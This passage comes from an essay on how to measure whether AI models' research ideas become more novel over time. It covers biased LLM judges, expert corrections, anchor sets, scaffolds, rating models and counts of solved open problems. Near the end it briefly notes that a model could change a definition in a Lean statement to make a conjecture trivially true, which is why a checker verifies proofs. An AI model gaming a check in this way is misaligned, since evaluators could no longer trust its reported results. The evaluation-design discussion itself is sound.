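| GPT-5.1 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

The requests in the last two columns differ almost only in the mention of reviewers, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to below chance. If ties count as wrong, it fell by 52.6 points, and the model's verdict changed on 55.8 percent of the pairs. This instability does not depend on the weak labels, since opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

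The higher accuracy in the middle column may not come from better judgment of novelty. When people had written both ideas, each judge's accuracy with that column's request was within 1.3 points of its accuracy with the detailed definition. Dropping the mention of reviewers lowered accuracy by 1 to 11 points on those pairs, but by 6 to 49 points when one idea was machine-written. In the mixed pairs, the mention may have led the judge to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper. The effect persisted when the researchers put all the ideas into the same two-part format, so writing style alone doesn't explain it, but the content could still have revealed which ideas came from real papers.

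The detailed definition warned judges not to credit routine combinations of known methods. Without that warning and two related ones, all six judges were 5 to 13 points less accurate at choosing between human-written and machine-written ideas.

Sternlicht and colleagues also ran a comparison like the one between models A and B, in which judges chose between ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family, without assuming which model was more original. Rewording the request changed between 13 and 57 percent of a judge's verdicts. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 in 38.3 percent of pairs with one wording and 66.9 percent with another. Ties did not count as wins, so Opus 4.5 did not necessarily lose the other pairs. Still, a team could report a clear lead for the stronger model or no lead at all, depending on a sentence in its instructions. Win rates varied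 less with the OpenAI judges, by at most 7.1 percentage points.

### When related papers mislead the judge

Retrieving five related abstracts for each judge to read helped only some judges, by 16 points at most, and made others slightly worse. To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had reached the right verdict without the abstracts and the wrong one with them.

In some cases, the abstracts made a novel idea look old. Reviewers had praised one idea for joining two concepts, but after reading separate papers on each concept, the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In other cases, the judge had recognised a machine-written idea as routine but decided it was new when none of the five abstracts fully covered it. The researchers had told the judge to assess novelty in relation to the papers provided, which probably encouraged this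 second mistake.

More searching didn't solve the problem. A newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could search the web without limit but scored 0.78 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Opus 4.6, given five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested two programs built to check novelty, one of them from The AI Scientist. Both were less accurate than the cheapest request they made to an ordinary model.

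### Machine-written questions and claims of novelty

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested judges on research questions, which are simpler to assess than full proposals. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 published computer science papers. Six models each read the papers behind a published question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness, and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

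The scoring format made a large difference here too. When the judges scored each question separately, both rated at least one of GPT-5.5's five questions less obvious than the published authors' question in 27.2 percent of cases. When they scored the questions side by side, the share rose to 49.1 percent.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then had two experts compare 50 of the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's best question from the same background papers. The experts didn't know which was which, and they assessed only non-obviousness.

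| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Part of the judges' preference may come from the comparison itself, which sets the highest of five scores against a single score. If the scores were random, with no ties, one of GPT-5.5's five questions would come first five times out of six (83 percent). Gemini's 82 percent is therefore weak evidence of a bias towards machine-written questions. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is harder to dismiss, although the experts agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time and may have recognised some of the published work.

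The experts said many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Gemini could detect this when the researchers asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, with higher scores for questions more tied to a single source, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and even the broadest of GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35. The team could therefore learn more from a judge by asking about specific faults than by asking only for a novelty score.

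Judges may also reward authors for saying that their work is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied about 99,000 journal articles from a national assessment of British research. ChatGPT had scored the articles on a scale from 1 to 4, using only their titles and abstracts. About one abstract in six contained at least one of 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "a novel approach", and these abstracts scored higher on average. The difference was largest for originality. In health and life sciences, it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

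Kousha and Thelwall caution that the phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because people who have done original work have good reason to say so. They also could not check whether experts gave the same articles higher marks, because the assessment's scores for individual articles had been deleted. They describe an experiment by M. Li and colleagues that provides better evidence of a cause. Language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make the novelty claims bolder or more cautious. Bolder claims generally raised the scores from five model reviewers and more cautious claims generally lowered them, though the effect varied between reviewers. If model B has only learned to describe its ideas more boldly than model A, a judge could mistake the change for a gain in novelty.

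### Middling grades and hedged answers

In other tests, language models tended to avoid the lowest and highest novelty grades. *Is this Idea Novel?* introduces RINoBench, a benchmark of ideas from ICLR submissions that reviewers graded for novelty in 2022 and 2023. Seven models, the newest of which was GPT-5, read 277 ideas alongside related abstracts and predicted each idea's grade from 1 to 5. They mostly predicted 3 or 4. None predicted a 1 for any of the 15 ideas with that grade, and they rarely predicted a 5 correctly.

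The best models missed the reviewers' grade by 0.93 points on average. A program that always answered 3 would have missed by only 0.86, given how the reviewers' grades were spread. The models' written reasons were much closer to the reviewers' than their grades were, so a sensible explanation does not guarantee a sound score. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favorable account of models' explanations. It compared their written assessments of novelty with reviewers' comments on 1,684 conference papers and concluded that current models have a limited understanding of novelty.

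A model may also recognize that a question is new when asked for a yes or no, but not say so plainly in an ordinary answer. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers that had appeared after the models' training. He asked each model whether anyone had already studied the question, first as a researcher might ask and then, in a separate session, for a yes or no. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no for 98 percent of the questions, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers plainly said that the question was open. Most of the others said that related work had already done much of the research. The gap between the two kinds of answer was at least 30 percentage points in all six leading systems.

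Zyskind then gave 22 models the same questions and related papers. More capable models, as ranked by a public index, judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.65) but also had larger gaps between their verdicts and their ordinary answers (0.81). So if the team replaced its judge with a stronger one each year, its count of answers that call an idea new could fall even if the ideas were just as new and the judge had become more accurate. Asking for a yes or no, with a probability, avoids most of this problem. The results are somewhat uncertain because language models labelled the answers, and most of the questions came from machine learning.

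Much of the hedging came from one closely related paper. When Zyskind replaced that paper with one that only shared its topic, the share of hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent. The replacement had much less effect when the model already remembered the original paper. Removing recent papers from the search results is therefore not enough to make a judge assess novelty as of an earlier date, because it may still know those papers from training.

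Judges may also recognise the papers in a benchmark. Many of the RINoBench submissions have been online for years, and Zyskind's recognition check flagged 72 percent of the ideas with the highest novelty grade but only 33 percent of those with the lowest. A judge could treat familiarity as a sign that an idea had earned a high grade, or it could mistake the paper that introduced the idea for earlier work. In their ordinary answers, the six leading systems classed 58 percent of the top-graded ideas and 28 percent of the lowest-graded ones as already studied.

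Recognising the ideas did not seem to affect how well the judges separated high-graded ones from low-graded ones (0.67 with recognition and 0.68 without, where 0.5 is guessing). Even so, a team checking whether a judge can identify new work should test it on papers published after the judge's training.

### How judges can both over-rate and under-rate novelty

A judge whose scores stay near the middle of the scale will over-rate unoriginal ideas and under-rate original ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's score is always 4 plus 0.4 times the experts' score. An idea that experts rate 3 gets 5.2 from the judge, and one they rate 8 gets 7.2, so a five-point difference shrinks to two. If most AI ideas are in the lower part of the scale, such a judge will over-rate them on average while under-rating the best ones.

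This doesn't explain why the judges in RQ-Bench reversed the experts' order, since a judge that only compressed the scale would still rank the ideas correctly. Those judges may have been rewarding something other than novelty, such as the way GPT-5.5 writes about gaps in the literature. It also doesn't explain the hedged answers in Zyskind's study, where the models could usually identify the question as open. The error also depends on what the judge reads. Giving GPT-5.4 five abstracts made it judge some new ideas as old and some old ideas as new.

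There is therefore no standard amount to subtract from a judge's scores. The team has to measure its own judge's error on its own models' ideas.

### Correcting the judge with expert ratings

The team can keep the low cost of a judge and remove its average error by having experts rate some of the same ideas:

1. Freeze the judge. The model version, the instructions, the settings and the retrieval method all stay the same, and this one judge scores every idea from both models. An open model that the team can store is safer than a commercial one that the developer may withdraw.
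2. Draw a random subset of ideas from each model and have one panel of experts rate them on the same scale, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model wrote each idea.
3. For each model, subtract the judge's score from the experts' score on every idea in the subset, and average the differences. This average is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the judge's average for all of that model's ideas.

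corrected average = judge's average over all ideas + average of (expert score − judge score) over the subset

In the invented case, the calculation might look like this:

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all ideas | 6.6 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Correction from the experts | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Corrected average | 5.3 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

The judge overrates both models, but it overrates model B more, so correcting its scores removes a third of the hypothetical gain. Model A's corrected average differs from the 5.0 in the original example because one new panel has now rated both models' ideas.

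As with ideas chosen for execution, the subset must be random, because the judge's top-rated ideas would include many it had overrated. The correction also applies only to averages. A judge that is too high by 1.6 points on average may be right about one idea and off by four points on the next, so subtracting 1.6 from each score will not show which idea is best.

How many ratings this saves depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. With thousands of judged ideas, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between expert and judge scores in the subset. Their variance is:

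variance of the differences = *e*² + *j*² − 2 × *c* × *e* × *j*

Here *e* and *j* are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and *c* is the correlation between them. The earlier invented variance of 1.73 for an average of three expert ratings makes *e* about 1.32, and we can suppose that *j* is 1. Without a judge, experts would need to rate about 75 ideas from each model to detect the corrected gap of 0.6 reliably. With a judge and *c* at 0.6, the variance falls to 1.15 and they would need about 50. If *c* is only 0.2, the variance rises to 2.20 and they would need about 96, so the judge would make the estimate worse. On these invented figures, the judge helps only if *c* is above about 0.38.

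The saving is modest even with a good judge, because the experts' own scores are noisy. The average of three expert ratings has a reliability of 0.56, as calculated earlier, so even a judge that perfectly matched a very large panel would have a correlation of about 0.75 with that average. The team should measure the judge's correlation with the experts in a pilot and, if it is low, use the experts' averages alone.

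### Why each model generation needs its own correction

Experts are expensive, but measuring the correction only on model A and applying it to every later model would leave the gaps between models unchanged. If the team applies the invented correction of −1.3 to both models, their averages become 5.3 and 6.2, and the gap is still 0.9. Only a difference between the two models' corrections would change the gap, and the team can't know that difference without expert ratings of model B.

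The size of a judge's error seems to depend on which model wrote the ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues paired the same novel human ideas with ideas from five models. The judges' pairwise accuracy varied with the model and in several cases fell below chance. Ideas from GPT-5 misled the judges about as much as those from the newer GPT-5.4, so the error does not simply grow with the strength of the model that wrote the ideas. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in novelty, since a stronger model is more likely to produce an idea as novel as the human one.

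A frozen judge's training data also ends at a fixed date. A judge from 2026 may therefore rate an idea as new when a model took it from a paper published in 2028. Later models can repeat more of the literature published after the judge's cutoff, so the judge would tend to overrate them more each year, even if they were no more original. Retrieval would catch some of these cases. The experts' search for earlier work should catch more, which would make the correction larger for later models.

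The scaffold can have a similar effect. Suppose model B's scaffold generates hundreds of ideas and uses a language model to pick the best, while model A's does not. If that language model shares the judge's biases, it will tend to pick ideas that the judge over-rates. The judge would then give model B a higher score, and if the team's experts did not over-rate the same ideas, the team would find a larger negative correction.

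The team therefore needs experts to rate a new random subset of each new model's ideas. The experts should also rate some of the older models' ideas again at the same time, so that all the corrections being compared come from one panel. If the judge, its instructions or the mix of topics changes, the team also needs new corrections for every model in the series.

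## Keeping scores comparable from one model generation to the next

Evaluators rarely rate old and new ideas together. They have run most tests of research agents only once, on models that developers have since replaced. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists several, including Si and colleagues' two experiments with research ideas and PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21 percent on PaperBench in early 2025. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for any of the tests from that period.

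They argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while a success remains valid because later models add to it. That works for tests with a fixed standard, such as reproducing a known result, but an average novelty score has no such standard. Researchers also can't build a series from scores in different publications because, as Sternlicht and colleagues point out, those who introduce a new system for producing ideas typically score it with their own model judge.

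### Studies that followed models over time

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) was an early attempt to track models' scores over time. In February and March 2025, Haase and colleagues gave 14 models two creativity tests designed for people. In the Divergent Association Task, a model lists ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning, and a program scores the average distance between them. In the Alternative Uses Task, it lists unusual uses for common objects. Haase and colleagues compared the results with published scores from earlier studies and found no evidence that models had become more creative over 18 to 24 months. On the word task, GPT-4 had scored better than 83 percent of people in a 2023 study, but GPT-4o scored better than only 43 percent in 2025.

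The comparison between the 2023 and 2025 scores is weak because they came from different studies, and small changes in the instructions can change a score a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on the word test was at the 78th percentile of human scores when the instructions named the test and at the 49th when they didn't. The next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4 percentile points higher with the test named and 25 points higher without. On the uses task, the 2025 average was higher than GPT-4's from 2023 (3.67 against 3.22), but the 2023 figure covered only five objects and chance could explain the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that creativity had stopped rising.

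Later studies disagree about the direction of change. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites research in which models' divergent thinking improved over time, and attributes conflicting results from comparisons between models and people to differences in method. Results may also depend on the task. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks. The largest models led smaller open ones by about 15 percent in creative writing and logical reasoning but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Scores on word-list tests could therefore stay flat across generations while models improved at other creative work.

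For *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts, with the same settings, to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, rather than using borrowed scores. They measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. On the uses task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 everyday open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The newer models' answers resemble one another more, but that doesn't mean that each answer is less novel. The researchers compared whole lists without controlling for length or layout, so part of the fall on the uses task may come from newer models formatting their lists alike.

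*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the comparison of models A and B. It tested a 2025 model and a 2026 model from each of four families of open models, asking each for research ideas on the same 15 machine-learning topics with the same sets of papers. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the novelty of ideas from both years. When the judge compared the ideas only with the supplied papers, the newer model scored higher in three families and lower in the fourth, Google's Gemma. When the judge also searched the web for earlier work, novelty scores did not change significantly in any family. Without that search, the results would have suggested progress in three families. However, the web check covered only 90 ideas per model, so it could have missed a modest gain, and the models were fairly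 small.

### Storing old outputs and rating them again

The team can separate drift from progress only if it still has model A's ideas. Developers withdraw old models, so the team may never be able to produce the same ideas again. It should store every output with its date, the exact model version, the instructions, the scaffold and the budget, along with the candidates the system rejected. It should also keep each rater's scores and the earlier papers the rater cited.

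When model B arrives, one panel rates A's stored ideas and B's new ones in random order, without knowing which is which. In the invented case, this panel gives A's ideas an average of 5.3, where the first panel gave them 5.0, and gives B's ideas 5.9:

raw gain = 5.9 − 5.0 = 0.9

drift = 5.3 − 5.0 = 0.3

like-for-like gain = 5.9 − 5.3 = 0.6

Model A's ideas have not changed, so a third of the raw gain in this invented example comes from more generous raters or from chance. The like-for-like gain does not use the first panel's scores, and it should be the team's main result.

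By the fifth or sixth model, rating every stored idea again would cost too much. The team can instead keep an anchor set, a smaller selection that every panel rates. The set should include ideas from across the rating scale, because raters may become more generous towards weak ideas without changing their view of strong ones. It should also mix ideas from several models with human ones, in case raters' attitudes change towards only one of these sources.

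A small anchor set gives an imprecise estimate of drift. If the variance from raters and chance is 2.27, the invented figure used earlier, and each anchor gets three ratings per round, 30 anchors give an estimate with a standard error of 0.22. The invented drift of 0.3 would then be hard to distinguish from zero. With 120 anchors the standard error falls to 0.11, although a few unusually strict raters could add to it.

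Anchors also become less useful over time. If the team publishes them, later models may learn them in training, and raters may recognise them. The team should therefore keep the set private and replace a few anchors in each round. A new anchor must appear alongside the old ones in at least one round before it replaces one of them, or the team won't know how the two compare.

Topics become less reliable as tests for a similar reason. Researchers may have answered a question from the first round by the third, and a newer model may have been trained on the answer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) shows how hard this is to avoid. It compares models' proposals with human papers from 2026, and four of its six models came out that year, so their training data may include some of those papers. Leaving these models out would have limited the test to outdated ones. The team can add new topics in every round and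 report their results separately from those on the old topics. If model A is still available, the team should test it on the new topics too. If model B improves on model A only on the old topics, the gain probably comes from material in model B's training data.

People's work changes too. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, word choice shows that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 had help from language models, and the share of mathematics preprints that disclose substantive use of AI rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in August. The content may be changing as well. Bao and colleagues analysed 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share with no null claim had been falling for years, then rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing does not prove that AI caused the reversal.

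The team should therefore recruit new human writers in each round, ask which AI tools they used and for what, and keep the first round's human proposals among the anchors. If model B comes closer to the new human proposals but no closer to the first round's, the gap has narrowed because the human proposals changed, not because the model improved.

### A fixed scaffold and the best available one

A scaffold can substantially change a model's score. In September 2026 results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with one scaffold and 99.9 percent with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an AI system must learn to play without instructions, and it does not measure novelty in research.

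ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, calls these scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two best scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort. With both harnesses at the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8 and 99.9 percent, so the harness made a larger difference than the gap between the two best scores.

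Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's gain over Sol was 54.9 points, not 92.1. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how Sol had also scored higher with a better scaffold, which retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations.

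The team should run two tracks and always keep them separate. In the fixed track, models A and B use the same scaffold, instructions, search tool and budget, so this track measures the effect of changing the model. Prices fall, and $100 may pay for far more attempts next year, so the team should fix the number of candidate ideas and the amount of text a model may produce, and record the cost.

The open track runs each model with the best scaffold available at the model's release and reports the cost. This measures what a laboratory could get from AI that year. A gain in this track may come from better software, a bigger budget or a better model.

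A fixed scaffold can also bias the comparison. It may suit the model it was designed for, and a newer model may do badly with memory limits or instructions that the older one needed. If model B gains much more in the open track than in the fixed one, the team can run model A in B's scaffold. A large improvement in A would show that much of the open-track gain came from the scaffold.

### The same idea at two dates

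An idea's novelty score, unlike a puzzle game score, can depend on when the idea is rated. If researchers publish one of model A's ideas a year after the model wrote it, a later rater will find their paper and may give the idea a 2, even though it was new when the model wrote it.

The team can choose between two as-of dates. One is the day the model produced the output. Judging each idea as of that day shows whether the model went beyond what researchers had published by then, so it's the better date for testing whether newer models do more novel work.

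The other choice is to judge all outputs against the literature as of one date, such as the day of the latest round. This shows which ideas are still new today, which suits a laboratory looking through old proposals for something to pursue. It is a poor basis for a trend because other people have had longer to publish the older models' ideas. In an invented example, three models appear a year apart and each scores 5.5 at its own date, but every idea loses 0.4 points a year as other people publish similar work. If all three are scored on the date the third model appears, they get 4.7, 5.1 and 5.5, so the scores rise steadily even though the models have not improved.

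If the team closed the corpus for both models on the day model A wrote its ideas, anything model B took from papers published later would count as new, so this early common date would not make the scores comparable.

In the invented case, the new panel gave A's ideas an average of 5.3 when judging them as of their own date. If that average fell to 4.9 as of model B's date, the gap between the models would grow from 0.6 to 1.0. Both gaps would be correct, but 0.4 of the larger one would come from a year of other people's publications.

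Raters can give both scores in one sitting. They first score the idea after seeing only papers from before its date, then score it again after seeing the later ones. The order matters because raters can't forget a paper once they have read it. A specialist who already knows the later work may still find the old idea obvious, so the form should include a question about whether raters know that work. Model judges can have the same weakness.

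An old model that is run again could also lose points for repeating work published after its training ended. If the team runs model A on a new topic in 2027, its ideas are dated 2027, but it may have no access to anything published since its training. A search tool reduces this disadvantage, and the team can count how many of A's ideas match papers published between the end of its training and the 2027 run.

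### Linking many rounds

After several rounds, the team will have AI models that no panel has rated side by side. Two statistical models can place them on one scale if enough of the comparisons overlap.

The Bradley–Terry model works with pairwise choices. It gives each AI model a strength, here *a* for A and *b* for B, and predicts how often raters will find B's idea the more novel of a pair:

probability that raters choose B = e^*b* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

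The number e is about 2.72. Only the difference between strengths matters, so the team can set *a* to 0. If raters choose B's idea in 60 of 100 pairs, *b* is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. Suppose that a later panel compares B with a third model, C, and also chooses the newer model's idea in 60 of 100 pairs. C's strength is then 0.81, and the model predicts that C would win about 69 percent of pairs against A. (These results are invented too.)

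The team should test that prediction by including some pairs of A and C. If C wins only 55 percent of them, the two panels may have meant different things by novelty, and the indirect comparison through B is unreliable.

A rater's general strictness has little effect on pairwise choices, because each rater reads both ideas. Bao and colleagues used this advantage to train a small language model on pairs of ideas rated by the same scientist, with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. On new pairs, it agreed with scientists about which idea was more novel 69 percent of the time in biology and 64 percent in social science. The best existing model trained on general human preferences agreed with them 49 percent of the time. But pairwise choices alone can't show whether either idea is novel, because one model would still rank first if every model produced stale ideas.

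The many-facet Rasch model works with scores and estimates how strict each rater is. Strictness can be a large effect even among model judges. Wang and colleagues had three of them score the quality of the same 900 ideas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their scores agreed at only 0.20, but at 0.55 after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between the judges' averages. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how high to score in general. For a rater choosing between a score *k* and the score just below it, a simple form of the model is:

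ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *N* − *S* − *F*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives the score *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score one point lower. The left side is the natural logarithm of their ratio, which is 0 when the two scores are equally likely and positive when the higher one is more likely. *N* is the novelty of the idea, *S* is the severity of the rater, and *F*ₖ is how hard it is to earn *k* instead of *k* − 1 on this scale. The team can add more terms, such as terms for separate questions on the form.

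Suppose an idea has novelty 1.0 and the step from 5 to 6 has difficulty 0.5. For a strict rater with severity 0.5, the log-odds of a 6 over a 5 are 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the log-odds are 1.0, so a 6 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 5, even though the idea's novelty is the same.

The anchors link the two rounds. In the first round, the team sets the raters' average severity to 0 and estimates each anchor's novelty as of its own date. In the second, it keeps those novelty values fixed. If the new panel gives the anchors higher scores, the statistical model estimates a lower severity for that panel and lowers its novelty estimates for B's ideas to match. Someone who rates in both rounds should get a separate severity estimate for each, because people's standards change.

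Without anchors or some other overlap, the team could not use the model to determine whether higher scores came from a more lenient panel or better ideas. Even with overlap, the model relies on each rater being equally strict with every proposal. A rater who marks down only proposals that sound machine-written violates this assumption. The team can check for this by estimating severity separately on the human and AI anchors.

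Errors also build up along a chain. If each link between neighbouring rounds has an independent standard error of 0.2 points, four links together have a standard error of 0.4 points. Some of the oldest outputs should therefore stay in every round, so that the newest model can be compared directly with the first.

### Each model is one observation

Ratings of hundreds of papers can make a trend look far more certain than it is. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the paper on The AI Scientist, describes tests of an early, template-based version of the system. The system produced ideas and papers in three areas of machine learning, with 50 new ideas requested in each run. The tests used only four language models, so they contribute only four observations to a trend across models.

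The papers are not independent because every paper from one model shares whatever is peculiar to that model, such as a training choice or a habit of phrasing. More papers give a better estimate of the model's own average, but they do not show how much another model from the same year would have differed. The variance of a model's average, as a measure of its model generation, is:

variance = *m*² + *w*² / *n*

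Here *m* is the standard deviation between models released at about the same time, *w* is the standard deviation between ideas from one model, and *n* is the number of ideas. With invented values of 0.3 for *m*, 1.3 for *w* and 100 for *n*, the standard error of one model's average is 0.33, and adding more ideas could not bring it below 0.3.

The strength of the evidence from the invented gain of 0.6 depends on the claim. If the claim is only that model B's ideas are more novel than model A's, the ideas are the right unit, and the gain is more than three times the standard error of 0.18. The standard error rises to 0.46 for the claim that newer models in general are more original. The gain is then only 1.3 times the standard error, so chance differences between models could easily produce it.

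A fitted trend should therefore use one point per model, or include a statistical term for each model that has the same effect. A trend based on few points supports only a modest claim. If release date made no difference, three models would still score in rising order one time in six, and four models one time in 24.

Models from one company also tend to resemble each other, so ten versions from a single developer provide less evidence than ten from different developers. Patel and colleagues treated each pair of models as one observation. To keep large families from dominating, they repeated their analysis 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per family from each of nine release periods. Distances between models fell in all 1,000 repeats, which is good evidence that the direction of the change doesn't depend on which models they drew. The pairs are still not independent, because one unusual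 model affects every pair it belongs to.

### How the handling of data can change a trend

A long-running dispute about human science shows what can go wrong with a trend even when the data cover millions of papers. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. They used the CD index, which measures whether later work cites a paper instead of the sources the paper built on, or along with them:

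CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

Among later works, usually those of the next five years, *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. If *F* is 6, *B* is 2 and *R* is 2, the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4. If a paper has no recorded references, *B* and *R* are always 0, so it scores 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cites it.

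In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a software bug had omitted 972,161 papers with the maximum score from the published histogram, although the main analysis included them. When they removed the papers with this score, the decline in disruptiveness almost vanished. For patents, the decline shrank but remained. In a second database, 97 percent of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 of these papers, and 93 did have references. They concluded that the apparent decline mostly reflected better record-keeping, because fewer recent papers were missing their references in the data.

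The original researchers, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), disagreed. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, they used the critics' own database, left out all papers without references, and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also objected to the database itself, because a fifth of the records they could check were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which seldom cite anything. The share of such items fell from 40 to 8 percent over the period, which could by itself make papers without references rarer. The database used in the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, and it had references for 45 of those 48.

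The reply makes it likely that some decline is real, though its authors are defending their own finding. The size of the decline is less clear, and part of the disagreement may come from the choice of scale. In a regression that allows for missing references, Park and colleagues estimate a fall of 0.082 in the index for papers. A rise of that size would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile, because most papers have very similar scores even though the scale runs from −1 to 1. Average scores could therefore look almost flat on a graph while percentiles fell steeply.

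A novelty measure can have the same fault as the CD index. Suppose a program searches for earlier work and gives an idea the maximum score of 10 when the search returns nothing, even if the search tool failed. In an invented example, this happens to 10 percent of an older model's ideas and, after someone repairs the tool, to 2 percent of a newer model's. If the remaining ideas average 4.5 for the older model and 5.0 for the newer one, the overall averages are 5.05 and 5.10, so a real gain of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. If the tool had become less reliable instead, the same rule would have added a false gain.

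The team should record a failed search as missing, repeat it, and report the number of failed searches for each model. It should plot all the scores, including the highest and lowest, before averaging them. It also needs to decide which outputs and anchors to exclude before it knows which model that would favour. If a rule changes later, the team should apply the new rule to every stored output since the first round and publish the trend under both the old and new rules.

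## Counting solved problems and confirmed discoveries

Counting solved open problems relies much less on judgments of novelty than ratings, distances or model judges do. If nobody had published a solution by the as-of date, a correct solution is new, and in mathematics a computer can often check that it is correct. A count also needs no anchor set, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it. But people still have to decide which problems matter, and a count can mislead badly if nobody recorded the failed attempts.

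### How to run the count

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise four complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made about announcements of AI solutions. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and they seldom make clear how far mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. A team can deal with most of this by preparing the count in advance:

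1. Fix the list of open problems before any model attempts them.
2. Have specialists grade the importance of each problem at the same time, so that a later success cannot influence the grade.
3. Fix the scaffold, the number of attempts, the time and the money for each problem.
4. Record every attempt, including failures and crashed runs.
5. Verify each solution, with a proof checker if possible and otherwise with referees who don't know which model produced it.
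6. Search for earlier solutions, and search again a few months later.
7. Write down what people contributed at each stage.

Recording failed attempts can greatly change how successful AI appears. In January 2026, AI solutions to Paul Erdős's problems were attracting a lot of attention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of attempts put the success rate at one to two percent, mostly on easier problems. Software can keep such a record automatically. AutoMath, the program behind *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), keeps a registry of the problems it has attempted and a folder of work for each.

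### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. In September 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The problems range from forgotten puzzles to questions central to whole fields, so a count of how many have been solved means little. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult ones. He picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, on the criterion that a human's solution to any of them would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

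Each model receives a conjecture written in Lean and must prove or disprove it. The model works without human help or internet access, using an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It has one attempt, 72 hours and $300 per conjecture. A separate program then checks the proof and confirms that it proves the original statement, since a model could otherwise change a definition to make the conjecture trivially true.

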